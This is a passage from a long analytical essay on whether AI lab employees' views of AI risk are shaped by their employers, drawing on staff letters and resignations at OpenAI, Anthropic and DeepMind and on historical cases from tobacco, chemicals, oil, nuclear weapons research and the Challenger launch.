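A threat to resign works when the employer would lose a lot and the employee wouldn't. MIRI's Agent Foundations researchers had no leverage, because MIRI no longer wanted their work. The best researchers at frontier labs do have leverage. Curi reports that they are extremely scarce and get favorable vesting schedules, which presumably make it cheaper for them to leave. A lab that loses one also loses ground to whichever rival hires them. An OpenAI investor told Axios that AI CEOs have to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep such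 people.

The investor assumes that scarce researchers want caution, but researchers who wanted fewer safety reviews would have the same bargaining power. Also, only a small group has that power. If 30 famous scientists persuade a company to support a law, its strategy will match their views, but that doesn't explain why several thousand colleagues agree.

### The letter that brought Altman back

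When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it told staff little except that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Three days later, employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and then resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had helped dismiss Altman. The threat was believable because Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had promised a job to anyone who wanted to leave. Fortune (2023) credits the prospect of a mass departure with ending the crisis.

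People still disagree about why so many signed. Loyalty is one explanation, since many employees admired Altman and believed in what he was building. Some may also have wondered how a board that treated its chief executive this way would treat them.

Employees also had a financial reason to sign. Investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed without Altman. Each signature also gave other employees more reason to sign, because the more colleagues were ready to leave, the less the shares would be worth to anyone who stayed.

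Peer pressure could have had a similar effect. Once most names were on the letter, the missing ones were conspicuous, and Altman might soon be back in charge. In a company of 100 people, suppose 20 sign because they want their boss back, 75 sign only once they see at least 20 names, and five never sign. The letter ends up with 95 signatures, but if one of the first 20 had been on holiday, it would have stopped at 19. An outsider who saw 95 names couldn't tell whether 20 or 95 people had wanted the boss back.

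The board hadn't given a safety reason for Altman's dismissal, so OpenAI's staff could sign the letter without rejecting one. One participant in an online discussion therefore went too far in concluding that nearly all of them must oppose the company's charter, which puts its mission ahead of profit.

The letter is much better evidence of the staff's power than of their views on AI risk. OpenAI's leaders and staff agreed more afterwards partly because most of the directors who had dismissed Altman left the board. The result also strengthened the side that wanted to raise private capital and build quickly, so staff influence doesn't necessarily make a lab more cautious.

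### Brockman's donation and state AI laws

In 2026 some OpenAI employees pressed for more regulation. Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs pro-AI candidates for Congress, had said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna would give it $25 million in 2025 and another $25 million in 2026. Super PACs are American political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Employees criticized the support as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

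*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reported that Jason Kwon previewed a blog post about the company's politics for staff on June 1. The post, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), described Brockman's support as personal and said that no outside political group represented the company. Ten days later, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC had become such a distraction for them, and that he had no plans to donate more "at this time".

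Brockman's message is good evidence that the criticism mattered to him, since he brought up its effect on staff himself. But he may have had doubts earlier. The super PAC had expected the second payment by the end of March, and in May he had said he disagreed with some of its spending. In July a group of OpenAI employees said they would give more than $200,000 to a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. The alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for Brockman's reversal, though it had an interest in claiming a victory. Leading the Future kept the first $25 million and had another $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

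OpenAI also became friendlier to state regulation. It backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Curi collected several explanations. Researchers and other employees said they had helped push the company away from resisting regulation. A company spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said "what we're seeing in our own technology" and how fast it was advancing ultimately drove OpenAI's positions. People close to the companies said executives were adapting to a political backlash and wanted to shape rules they could no longer prevent.

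Each explanation flatters or suits the people who gave it. The political explanation best fits the late support for the California bill, because a company can earn goodwill by backing a bill it expects to pass anyway. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in policy debates, though the company dismissed three safety staff that same week.

### What shared evidence predicts

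According to the spokesperson, OpenAI's staff and leaders were responding to the same evidence. Lab employees do see unreleased models and incidents early. Korbak and colleagues wrote that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else", and two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack.

Suppose that employees at one lab put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, employees at another put it at 20%, and MIRI's staff put it at 80%. All of them then learn of an incident that is three times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. If they reason correctly, they all triple their odds:

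| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First lab | 10% | 25% |
| Second lab | 20% | 43% |
| MIRI | 80% | 92% |

Everyone becomes more worried, but risk estimates at the labs are still far below those at MIRI. Evidence that everyone has seen can explain why estimates rise together, but not why they differed beforehand. Evidence can explain a difference between employers only if one group has seen something that another hasn't. After a secret incident, for example, staff at the affected lab should become more worried first, and people elsewhere should follow once the incident is public.

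In the summer of 2026, concern seemed to rise across rival labs. Anthropic published research in June on AI that helps improve itself, and OpenAI's Hugging Face incident became public in July. *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reports that by September both Amodei and Altman were urging the industry to slow down, and OpenAI was going to delay its stock market listing. Neither CEO has authority over the other's staff, so pressure from a single employer can't explain the whole change.

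But rival labs also share interests. A slowdown that bound every lab would relieve each of the fear of falling behind, and might protect the leaders from new competitors. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who favored preparing for a slowdown, acknowledged that coordination raised antitrust problems. Researchers at different labs also share many friends. When a view becomes more common at several labs at the same time, that is therefore good evidence against pressure from one particular employer, but weaker evidence against pressures on the whole industry.

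### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to create the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

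Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the staff didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed their statement. Anthropic cited its June research, while OpenAI wrote that AI progress might one day become so fast that the world would need to pace it.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reproduces a count from that evening by Andrew Trask, who divided each company's signatures by its number of employees on LinkedIn. The figure for Meta comes from *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made the same day.

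| Company | Signatures | Share of staff | Some senior signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann, co-founders |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Google | 199 | 1.9% | Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer; Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment |
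| Meta | 62 | Not calculated | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI |

The shares are rough, and Google's is probably misleading. Trask divided Google's 199 signers by about 10,000 people, but some of the signers work outside DeepMind, and they make up only about 0.1% of Google's roughly 187,000 employees. The total number of signers kept rising, and Willison later put it at 1,324, including Sutskever, who now works at Safe Superintelligence.

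Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. This fits Coxon's impression that Anthropic's staff take the danger more seriously, but they also had a chief executive who had signed. Senior people seem to have been more likely to sign than their colleagues, and Mowshowitz thinks the organizers focused on them. Nearly a quarter of the signers in akrolsmir's copy, 267 of 1,134, were anonymous, although two of the largest employers supported the statement. Some may simply have wanted to avoid online abuse.

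People at competing companies gave similar reasons for signing. Matthew Rahtz, who works at Google and had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, called the recent pace of progress "a shock". Stephanie Chan, also at Google, wrote that AI kept surprising her even as she revised her predictions. Micah Carroll, at OpenAI, expected new models every couple of weeks to make misuse and misalignment significantly more dangerous. These similarities are what we would expect if the signers were responding to the same evidence, but fewer than one in ten left a comment, and those who did were trying to persuade the public.

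Signing also committed people to very little. The Decoder noted that the signers didn't agree. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", while his colleague Vie McCoy opposed stopping and looked forward to a galaxy full of superintelligences. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Amodei signed, and so did Coxon, who resigned from Amodei's company in protest that September with public support from several colleagues.

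Nate Soares of MIRI called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" but thought it played down the danger. He compared the signers to engineers who praise a bridge's potential for better commutes while arguing about whether it will collapse. His criticism fits MIRI's strategy as well as the statement fits the labs'. A lab can support better tools for slowing down and keep building at full speed until governments have them. Both groups may have responded to the summer's evidence, but they didn't arrive at the same policy.

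### Why the list can't show who led whom

Two earlier letters help put the number of signatures in perspective. In October 2025, a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public supported it. Only a handful of employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, and none of those companies' leaders did, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). In February 2026, Google and OpenAI employees backed Anthropic's refusal to let the US government use its AI for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Lee (2026) gave the early signature totals, and Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) suggested that the signatures could push the signers' employers to take the same position.

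| Letter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence, October 2025 | 6 | 4 | 5 (DeepMind only) |
| Military limits, February 2026 | Not invited | 47 | 176 |
| Tools for pacing AI, July 2026 | 546 | 350 | 199 |

The July request was much milder than a ban, and OpenAI supported it, so staff support for it does not show that they became far more worried in nine months, though some of them probably did. The February letter is a clearer sign of independence, because its signers asked their own employers to give something up.

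Several explanations fit the list of names on the July statement. A lab's staff may have started the statement, and leaders may have endorsed it because they couldn't risk offending so many researchers. Leaders may instead have made it safe for staff to sign. New evidence may have persuaded both groups, or the organizers may have chosen wording that people could accept without changing their minds.

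The known facts about the drafting don't settle the matter. Korbak and colleagues credit Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, with coining the term "pacing". Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). These accounts can both be true, since executives can edit an employee's idea before it reaches the public.

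The timing of the signatures is slightly more informative. The copy made on the day of publication already had 330 OpenAI signatures, out of an eventual total of at least 394, so most signers can't have been reacting to weeks of favorable publicity. The organizers had probably begun collecting names before publication, perhaps before the Hugging Face incident became public. But employees may have known privately that their leaders approved.

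Pressure to sign the July statement seems to have been much weaker than in 2023, when more than 90% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return. About 3% had signed the July statement by the end of the first day. The rest may have disagreed, worked in unrelated jobs such as sales, or not heard about it in time.

The organizers could learn more from records they may still have. If hundreds of Anthropic employees signed before they knew that Amodei would, his example can't explain their signatures, but if most signed in the hours after he told them, it probably explains many. Dated drafts would show whether executives weakened the request before endorsing it. The organizers could also survey signers about when they first came to think that the world needed a way to slow AI down.

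## Scientists employed in tobacco, chemicals, oil and nuclear weapons

Scientists in older hazardous industries also tended to hold views that suited their employers. The evidence about them is in some ways better than that about AI researchers, because lawsuits and journalists have exposed internal documents and, in tobacco and oil, we now know who was right.

### Chemicals and cancer

In the late 1970s, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed rules for deciding which workplace chemicals cause cancer. The sides people took in response seemed to depend on where they worked, even though the dispute looked scientific. To test this, Lynn (1986) interviewed 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists (specialists who measure and control workplace hazards) for *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks*.

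Scientists couldn't settle some of the questions with the data. One was whether carcinogens have a threshold, a dose below which they do no harm. If they do, a company can safely expose workers to small amounts. The National Academy of Sciences had found no conclusive biological evidence either way.

| Share who agreed that | Industry | University | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinogens have a threshold | 80% | 61% | 37% |
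| A substance proven to cause tumors in animals should count as a risk to people | 27% | 52% | 69% |

Lynn controlled for age, sex, region, religion and family background, and the differences between employers remained. But industry scientists were also more conservative, and conservatives were more likely to believe in thresholds, so companies may simply have attracted conservatives.

Lynn's figures allow a rough check on this. Of the respondents who had voted for Reagan in 1980, 79% believed in thresholds, against 50% of those who had voted for Carter, a gap of 29 points. Among the industry scientists, 74% had voted for Reagan. Even if no government scientist had voted for him, this difference in politics would produce a gap of only about 22 points (74% of 29) between industry and government. The actual gap was 43 points, so politics, at least as measured by one vote, accounts for at most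 about half of it. Other kinds of selection, or something that happened at work, must account for the rest.

Government scientists leaned toward caution about as strongly as industry scientists leaned away from it, with academics in between. The survey can't show which group was right, so it doesn't justify discounting only the industry scientists. The industry scientists also weren't just repeating a corporate line, since very few wanted weaker environmental regulation and 89% supported reducing cancer risks even if prices rose.

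Toxicologists showed a more suspicious pattern. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic), a short version of a 1992 paper, reports a survey of 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology. Those in industry saw chemicals as more benign than their colleagues in universities and government did. They were also somewhat more confident that animal tests in general predict effects on people. But when an animal test found that a chemical caused cancer, they tended to be less confident than the others that the result was relevant to people.

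Motivated reasoning would lead someone to trust animal tests except when the results are unwelcome, whereas a general distrust of the tests wouldn't depend on the results. Another, innocent explanation is that industry toxicologists may know of more chemicals that cause tumors in rats through a process that doesn't occur in people. The survey compared people in a single discipline, but it didn't follow anyone from one employer to another.

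Later surveys found similar differences in other countries. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* reports that British toxicologists in industry viewed chemicals more favorably than those in universities did. In Canada, *Intuitive Toxicology II* linked toxicologists' technical judgments to their employer, but also to their gender and worldview.

### Nuclear waste

Employers hire different mixes of specialists, which could by itself make their staffs disagree. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, accounted for field of research in a survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw more danger in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Even after accounting for field, scientists at universities or in state and local government saw greater risks than business consultants or scientists at federal organizations and private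 research laboratories.

Government scientists were the most cautious group in Lynn's interviews, but federal scientists were among the least worried in this survey, probably because their agencies had different jobs. The survey covered Colorado and New Mexico, where federal facilities produced or used nuclear materials, whereas many of Lynn's government scientists presumably worked on protecting people's health. Belonging to a government is therefore not enough reason to treat an AI safety institute as neutral or cautious.

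Politics seems to have mattered less than it did in Lynn's study. *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, a 1991 report by Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, covers what appear to be the same 1,011 scientists. The report found that ideology was an important indicator of how legislators saw the risks, but not of how scientists did. If so, the scientists probably hadn't chosen their employers based on politics, though they may have chosen them based on their view of nuclear power. Sandia National Laboratories, a federal nuclear weapons laboratory, paid for the report.

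### Learning to design nuclear weapons

Surveys like these record people's views after they have taken the job. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson wanted to know how people become weapons scientists. He studied the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California for two and a half years, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), and published the results in 1996 as *Nuclear Rites*.

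Gusterson found a range of political views among Livermore's scientists, so selection of conservative hawks doesn't explain why they approved of nuclear weapons. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reported that some were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War and that three-quarters were active Christians. They shared a conviction that their work was moral, because they saw the weapons as a deterrent that would prevent war. They also didn't fear the weapons they designed.

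Gusterson thought the laboratory helped produce this confidence. Scientists couldn't discuss their work in any detail at home, so their colleagues were the people best placed to question it. Nuclear tests served as initiation rituals. In a passage quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns for disarmament, Gusterson writes that the laboratory "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements" as well as their beliefs.

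This is the best evidence of socialization from the older industries, but Gusterson couldn't measure what people had believed before they arrived. Even the liberal recruits had been willing to take a job at a weapons laboratory, so they may have been closer to the shared belief than their politics suggests. The work also offered good funding and more freedom than a university or company would have. Donald King, an administrator who quit and joined the antinuclear movement, had the impression that most employees came because they needed work and the pay was good, and had hardly thought about whether the work was moral. An OpenAI employee described many colleagues similarly.

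A proposed ban on nuclear tests divided the scientists by age. Older scientists thought they had to explode bombs to test them, while younger ones thought simulations could do some of the testing. Both groups took it for granted that the laboratory should carry on.

Gusterson's own views changed too. He had been an antinuclear activist who expected to die in a nuclear war, but he softened after debating a Livermore scientist who impressed him at a local school. Livermore wasn't paying Gusterson, so getting to know the people who do a job may be enough to make the job seem more reasonable. Journalists and outside evaluators who spend time with AI researchers could be influenced in the same way.

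### Who wrote that passive smoking was harmless?

A company can also influence what scientists appear to think by choosing whom to fund. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 31 of them, and 29 of those (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 (13%) reached that conclusion.

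Barnes and Bero controlled for each review's quality, topic, year and whether it was peer-reviewed. The odds that a review would find passive smoking harmless were still about 88 times as high if an author had industry ties. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 to 477, but even the lower end is a large effect.

Reviews summarize studies that are already public, so secret evidence can't explain the difference. The money may have changed the authors' minds, but the companies could have got much the same result by finding and supporting authors who were already doubtful. There were 39 reassuring reviews in all, so there were doubters to choose from. Many of the affiliated authors were not tobacco company employees, so this is closer to a lawyer picking a sympathetic expert witness than to employees coming to agree with their employer.

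### What Philip Morris knew about nicotine

Scientists at a tobacco company could hold views that differed from the company's stated position. In *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, DeNoble told a federal court that he joined Philip Morris in 1980 because the company seemed to want a safer product. His job was to help find a substitute for nicotine that would have the same effect on the brain but do less harm to the heart. The research was based on the assumption that people smoke mainly because nicotine's effects on the brain are rewarding, and in four years he never heard anyone at the company seriously challenge it.

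DeNoble's team gave rats a lever that injected nicotine into a vein, and the rats kept pressing it. They stopped when given a drug that blocks nicotine in the brain, but not when given one that blocks it only in the rest of the body. A scientific journal accepted a paper on the results, but in July 1983 managers told DeNoble to withdraw it. The only study they encouraged him to publish suited the company because it found that rats behaved normally after their nicotine was taken away.

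Even colleagues knew little about the work. For about the first two years, the team couldn't discuss it at the company's research meetings, and staff brought in the animals at night or very early in the morning. Managers also asked DeNoble to criticize outside reports on addiction as if he were an academic who had never seen the company's data. The company could then use his criticism publicly without drawing on what it knew.

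In April 1984 Philip Morris closed the laboratory and told DeNoble to kill the animals. He testified that he was told this was because the work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. His confidentiality agreement had no end date. When he presented some of the research at a conference two years later, a company lawyer wrote to tell him he had breached it.

The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Testimony* reports that the heads of the cigarette companies swore before a congressional subcommittee on April 14, 1994, that nicotine was not addictive. DeNoble testified to the same subcommittee two weeks later. According to the Los Angeles Times (1994), Philip Morris had already denied that its research found nicotine addictive and that it had suppressed the results. The first denial is at least arguable, because DeNoble himself had written that lever-pressing alone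 doesn't prove addiction, and nicotine was a weaker reward for rats than cocaine. The second is much harder to accept, given the withdrawn paper and the lawyer's letter.

This case is the strongest example of the effect of speech rules. Some of Philip Morris's scientists had been unable to publish, but an outsider in 1990 might have thought the company's scientists had convinced themselves that nicotine was harmless.

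### Exxon's climate projections

Exxon's scientists were freer to publish than DeNoble was. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares those scientists' predictions with what happened. It covers 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers, which contained 16 projections of global temperature made between 1977 and 2003. Twelve came from models that the company's scientists had built or run, mostly with academic collaborators.

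Ten of the 16 projections were consistent with the warming that followed. Twelve were consistent after Supran and colleagues adjusted for differences between the greenhouse gas levels assumed in the models and the actual levels. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as those by university and government scientists.

The company's leaders gave the public a different impression. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science was "not now able to confirm" that fossil fuels had caused significant warming. He was still casting doubt on the link in a 2005 television interview, two years after company scientists published another paper projecting further warming.

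Exxon's climate scientists therefore did not converge on their employer's public position. Their results agreed with those of scientists elsewhere, as we would expect if both groups were following the same evidence. A scientist can apparently stay accurate at a company with a strong interest in the wrong answer, at least on subjects where calculations and measurements leave limited room for opinion.

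ExxonMobil has replied that its understanding of climate science developed along with that of the wider scientific community, according to *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*. That fairly describes its scientists' work, but it doesn't explain what its chief executive said. Supran and Oreskes have advised on some of the lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell off fossil fuel shares, so a critic could question their incentives as well. Readers can check their figures against the original graphs.

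### The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, openly disagreed with their managers while the launch of *Challenger* could still be stopped. On the evening of January 27, 1986, they told NASA by telephone that it should not launch the next morning. Freezing weather was forecast, and they feared that the rubber O-rings that sealed the rockets' joints would be too stiff to work. They advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous flight.

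NASA's managers objected strongly, and Thiokol asked for a break to discuss it privately. Roger Boisjoly, who had warned his superiors about the seals six months earlier, and his colleague Arnold Thompson again argued against launching. One senior manager then told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers voted to launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

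The engineers had a good case but presented it badly. Their charts focused on flights with O-ring damage, and one of those was in warm weather, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, later compared all the flights. Damage had occurred on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been less than 1%.

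A better chart might not have been enough. Contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night the engineers felt they had to prove it was unsafe, and they couldn't. NASA was also Thiokol's most important customer for the rockets, and the commission concluded that the company's managers had changed their position to accommodate NASA. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave more weight to habit. The shuttle had returned safely from flights with damaged O-rings, and each time engineers and managers came to see the damage as a little more normal.

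Vaughan's explanation is socialization, and she applies it to the engineers too, who had accepted earlier launches. But the night before the launch, the engineers disagreed with their managers and said so. The signed recommendation to launch that Thiokol sent NASA recorded only the managers' decision. An AI lab's statement that its staff consider a model safe to release could conceal a similar disagreement.

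### How AI companies differ

Tobacco executives denied the danger, so a document showing that their scientists took it seriously was a revelation. The leaders of AI labs already say that their technology could be catastrophic, so the public would learn little from a leaked memo in which a lab researcher predicted disaster. A memo showing that a lab privately doubted its own safeguards would be much closer to DeNoble's rat experiments, because the lab's strategy depends on the danger being manageable.

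AI researchers can also change employers more easily than many of these scientists could. Livermore staff who left weapons work might be unable to show a new employer what they had done. AI researchers should therefore sort themselves among labs by opinion faster than weapons scientists did, and fear of dismissal should matter less. But moving to a rival doesn't help a researcher who thinks every lab should stop, just as joining another tobacco company wouldn't have helped a chemist who thought nobody should sell cigarettes.

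The most important difference with AI is that the harm hasn't happened. Epidemiologists could count lung cancers among smokers and the people who lived with them, and researchers could compare Exxon's projections with 40 years of thermometer readings. Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of human extinction this way. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, by the psychologist Paul Slovic, argues that scientists' values influence their views most when they work at the limits of their expertise. Lynn's respondents were near those limits when asked about thresholds, and people who estimate extinction risk are probably well beyond them. We should therefore expect employers to influence estimates of AI risk at least as much, both at labs and at organizations worried about AI.

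AI has had near misses, such as OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Such an incident can look like a warning or like evidence that the system can tolerate some failures, as a damaged O-ring could on a shuttle that landed safely. Thiokol's engineers had two dozen flights to compare and still lost the argument once they had to prove that the launch was unsafe. Superintelligence has no comparable record, so whichever side has to prove its case will probably fail, whether it is a lab trying to show that its next system is safe or MIRI trying to show that it isn't.

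## What departing researchers revealed

AI researchers who resign often describe their disagreements with their employers publicly, sometimes on the day they leave. By contrast, Thiokol's engineers argued with their managers before the *Challenger* launch, but the public learned of it only from the later inquiry. If a researcher suddenly sounds more worried after leaving, their job may have kept them from speaking openly. To check this, we need to know what they had already said in public and to colleagues. We also need to know what they gave up, because someone who still owns shares in a lab still has a financial incentive after resigning.

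### OpenAI in 2024

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. In December 2022, Leike published an essay on why he was optimistic about OpenAI's approach to alignment, and the following July the company promised his team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for quite some time" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

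According to Leike, the company's leaders knew about the disagreement long before the public did. But he could have been sincerely optimistic about the technical problem and still thought OpenAI was neglecting it. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. Within two weeks Leike was working at Anthropic, a rival that stood to benefit from his criticism.

Daniel Kokotajlo had published detailed forecasts of rapid AI progress before OpenAI hired him in 2022. He later told The New York Times that he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety", and that Altman had agreed but little had changed. When he left in April 2024, he told his team that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. He refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement,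 which put his shares at risk, but the company soon dropped its threat and he apparently kept them.

William Saunders, who managed a small group on the Superalignment team, resigned that February after three years. Most of his public work had been technical research, such as a paper on language models that help people find mistakes in text. In early May he posted a short, neutral summary of his time at OpenAI on LessWrong. He answered "No comment" when a reader asked whether he had signed a non-disclosure agreement on leaving.

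OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement agreements later that month. In June Saunders signed the "Right to Warn" letter, and in July he said he had resigned because he didn't want to work for "the Titanic of AI". In September he told a Senate subcommittee that he had lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions by itself. It seems much more likely that he had held this criticism back than that he became more critical over those months, because he had already resigned when he wrote the neutral summary.

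Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years. In his farewell essay he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He had also raised concerns at work, and colleagues had told him they valued his willingness to do so. He said he left partly because he found it hard to be impartial about an organization while working closely with its people every day, and he was sure that his own analysis had been somewhat biased. Few insiders have said so directly that their workplace influenced their judgment, though Brundage couldn't say how much.

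### Departures in 2026

Two resignations in February 2026 drew attention as warnings about AI, although neither was mainly about extinction. Mrinank Sharma had led a team at Anthropic that researched safeguards against misuse. In a letter to colleagues that he also posted on X, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI was one. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and at Anthropic, where people faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. He gave no example that an outsider could check. He planned to return to Britain and perhaps study poetry, not to join a rival lab.

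Zoë Hitzig, an economist, spent two years at OpenAI and wrote a study with Tom Cunningham and others on how people use ChatGPT. She resigned the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in The New York Times. She didn't think advertising was always wrong, but she feared that OpenAI would come under growing pressure to exploit what people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs. She described a "slow realization" that the company had stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. Her private view of OpenAI had evidently moved away from her employer's while she worked there.

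Google DeepMind lost two of its best-known researchers in June. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reported that Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on its Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for predicting protein structures, went to Anthropic. Jumper had been at the company for nearly nine years and did not complain about safety when he announced the move. *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (Singh, 2026) described a fierce contest for talent, and DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, replied to Jumper with warm praise for their work together. *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) treated the departures as a sign that the lab might be falling behind its rivals. Neither departure is much evidence of what researchers at DeepMind think of AI risk.

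Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned from DeepMind the same month because Google had signed a Pentagon contract that he thought lacked safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026). He said he had spent months urging the company to adopt stronger restrictions. Around 600 Google employees had reportedly opposed the deal too.

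In 2024, Turner published an essay arguing that many common arguments for extinction risk were wrong. In September 2026, however, he wrote that "many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone", in a post reproduced by Zeteo. He was describing researchers in general, not giving his own estimate of the risk. The post should not be read as an explanation of his resignation three months earlier, for which he had given a different reason.

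### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Turner was responding to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, with seven posts on X. Coxon was 27 and had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He predicted superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he was leaving the industry altogether.

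Coxon doesn't seem to have been known as a dissenter. A former colleague, Will DePue, called him a "normal researcher", and *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher* (2026) says he understood the risks much as his peers did and was never the loudest critic. If so, his resignation may be better evidence of ordinary opinion at the labs than a famous pessimist's would be.

Money is a poor explanation for what he said. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that his shares there would have started to vest at six, so he left with none. (According to another report, he joined in July, about two months before he left.) He still owned shares in OpenAI, which gave him some reason to attack Anthropic, its main rival. But he was at least as harsh about OpenAI, whose staff he thought had not taken the stakes to heart. He also suggested that the world might need "a temporary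 ban on improving model capabilities", which would probably have made his OpenAI shares less valuable.

His comparison of the two workforces is open to doubt. He knew OpenAI well, but he had worked at Anthropic for only a few months, and a newcomer could easily mistake one team's views for those of a company with more than 5,000 employees. People at Anthropic may also talk about extinction more readily than people at OpenAI without thinking it more likely.

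Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. This seems at odds with his post, but both statements can be true if the post meant that the race itself was irresponsible. He feared what would come next, saying "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He had also noticed what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead. If he was right about the paranoia, Anthropic's staff may be too confident that they have to keep building, even if their fear of AI is reasonable.

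A sceptic can use the socialization argument against Coxon himself. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls the prediction of extinction "absolutely preposterous" and suggests that Coxon had been "huffing the fumes" of the labs. But Coxon read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on how AI might destroy humanity, while still at school. The labs may have strengthened his fear or made it seem more urgent, but he can't have first met the idea there. People who read that book as teenagers are probably also more likely than most to apply for a job at a lab, though none of this settles whether Coxon is right.

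### Replies from Anthropic and OpenAI

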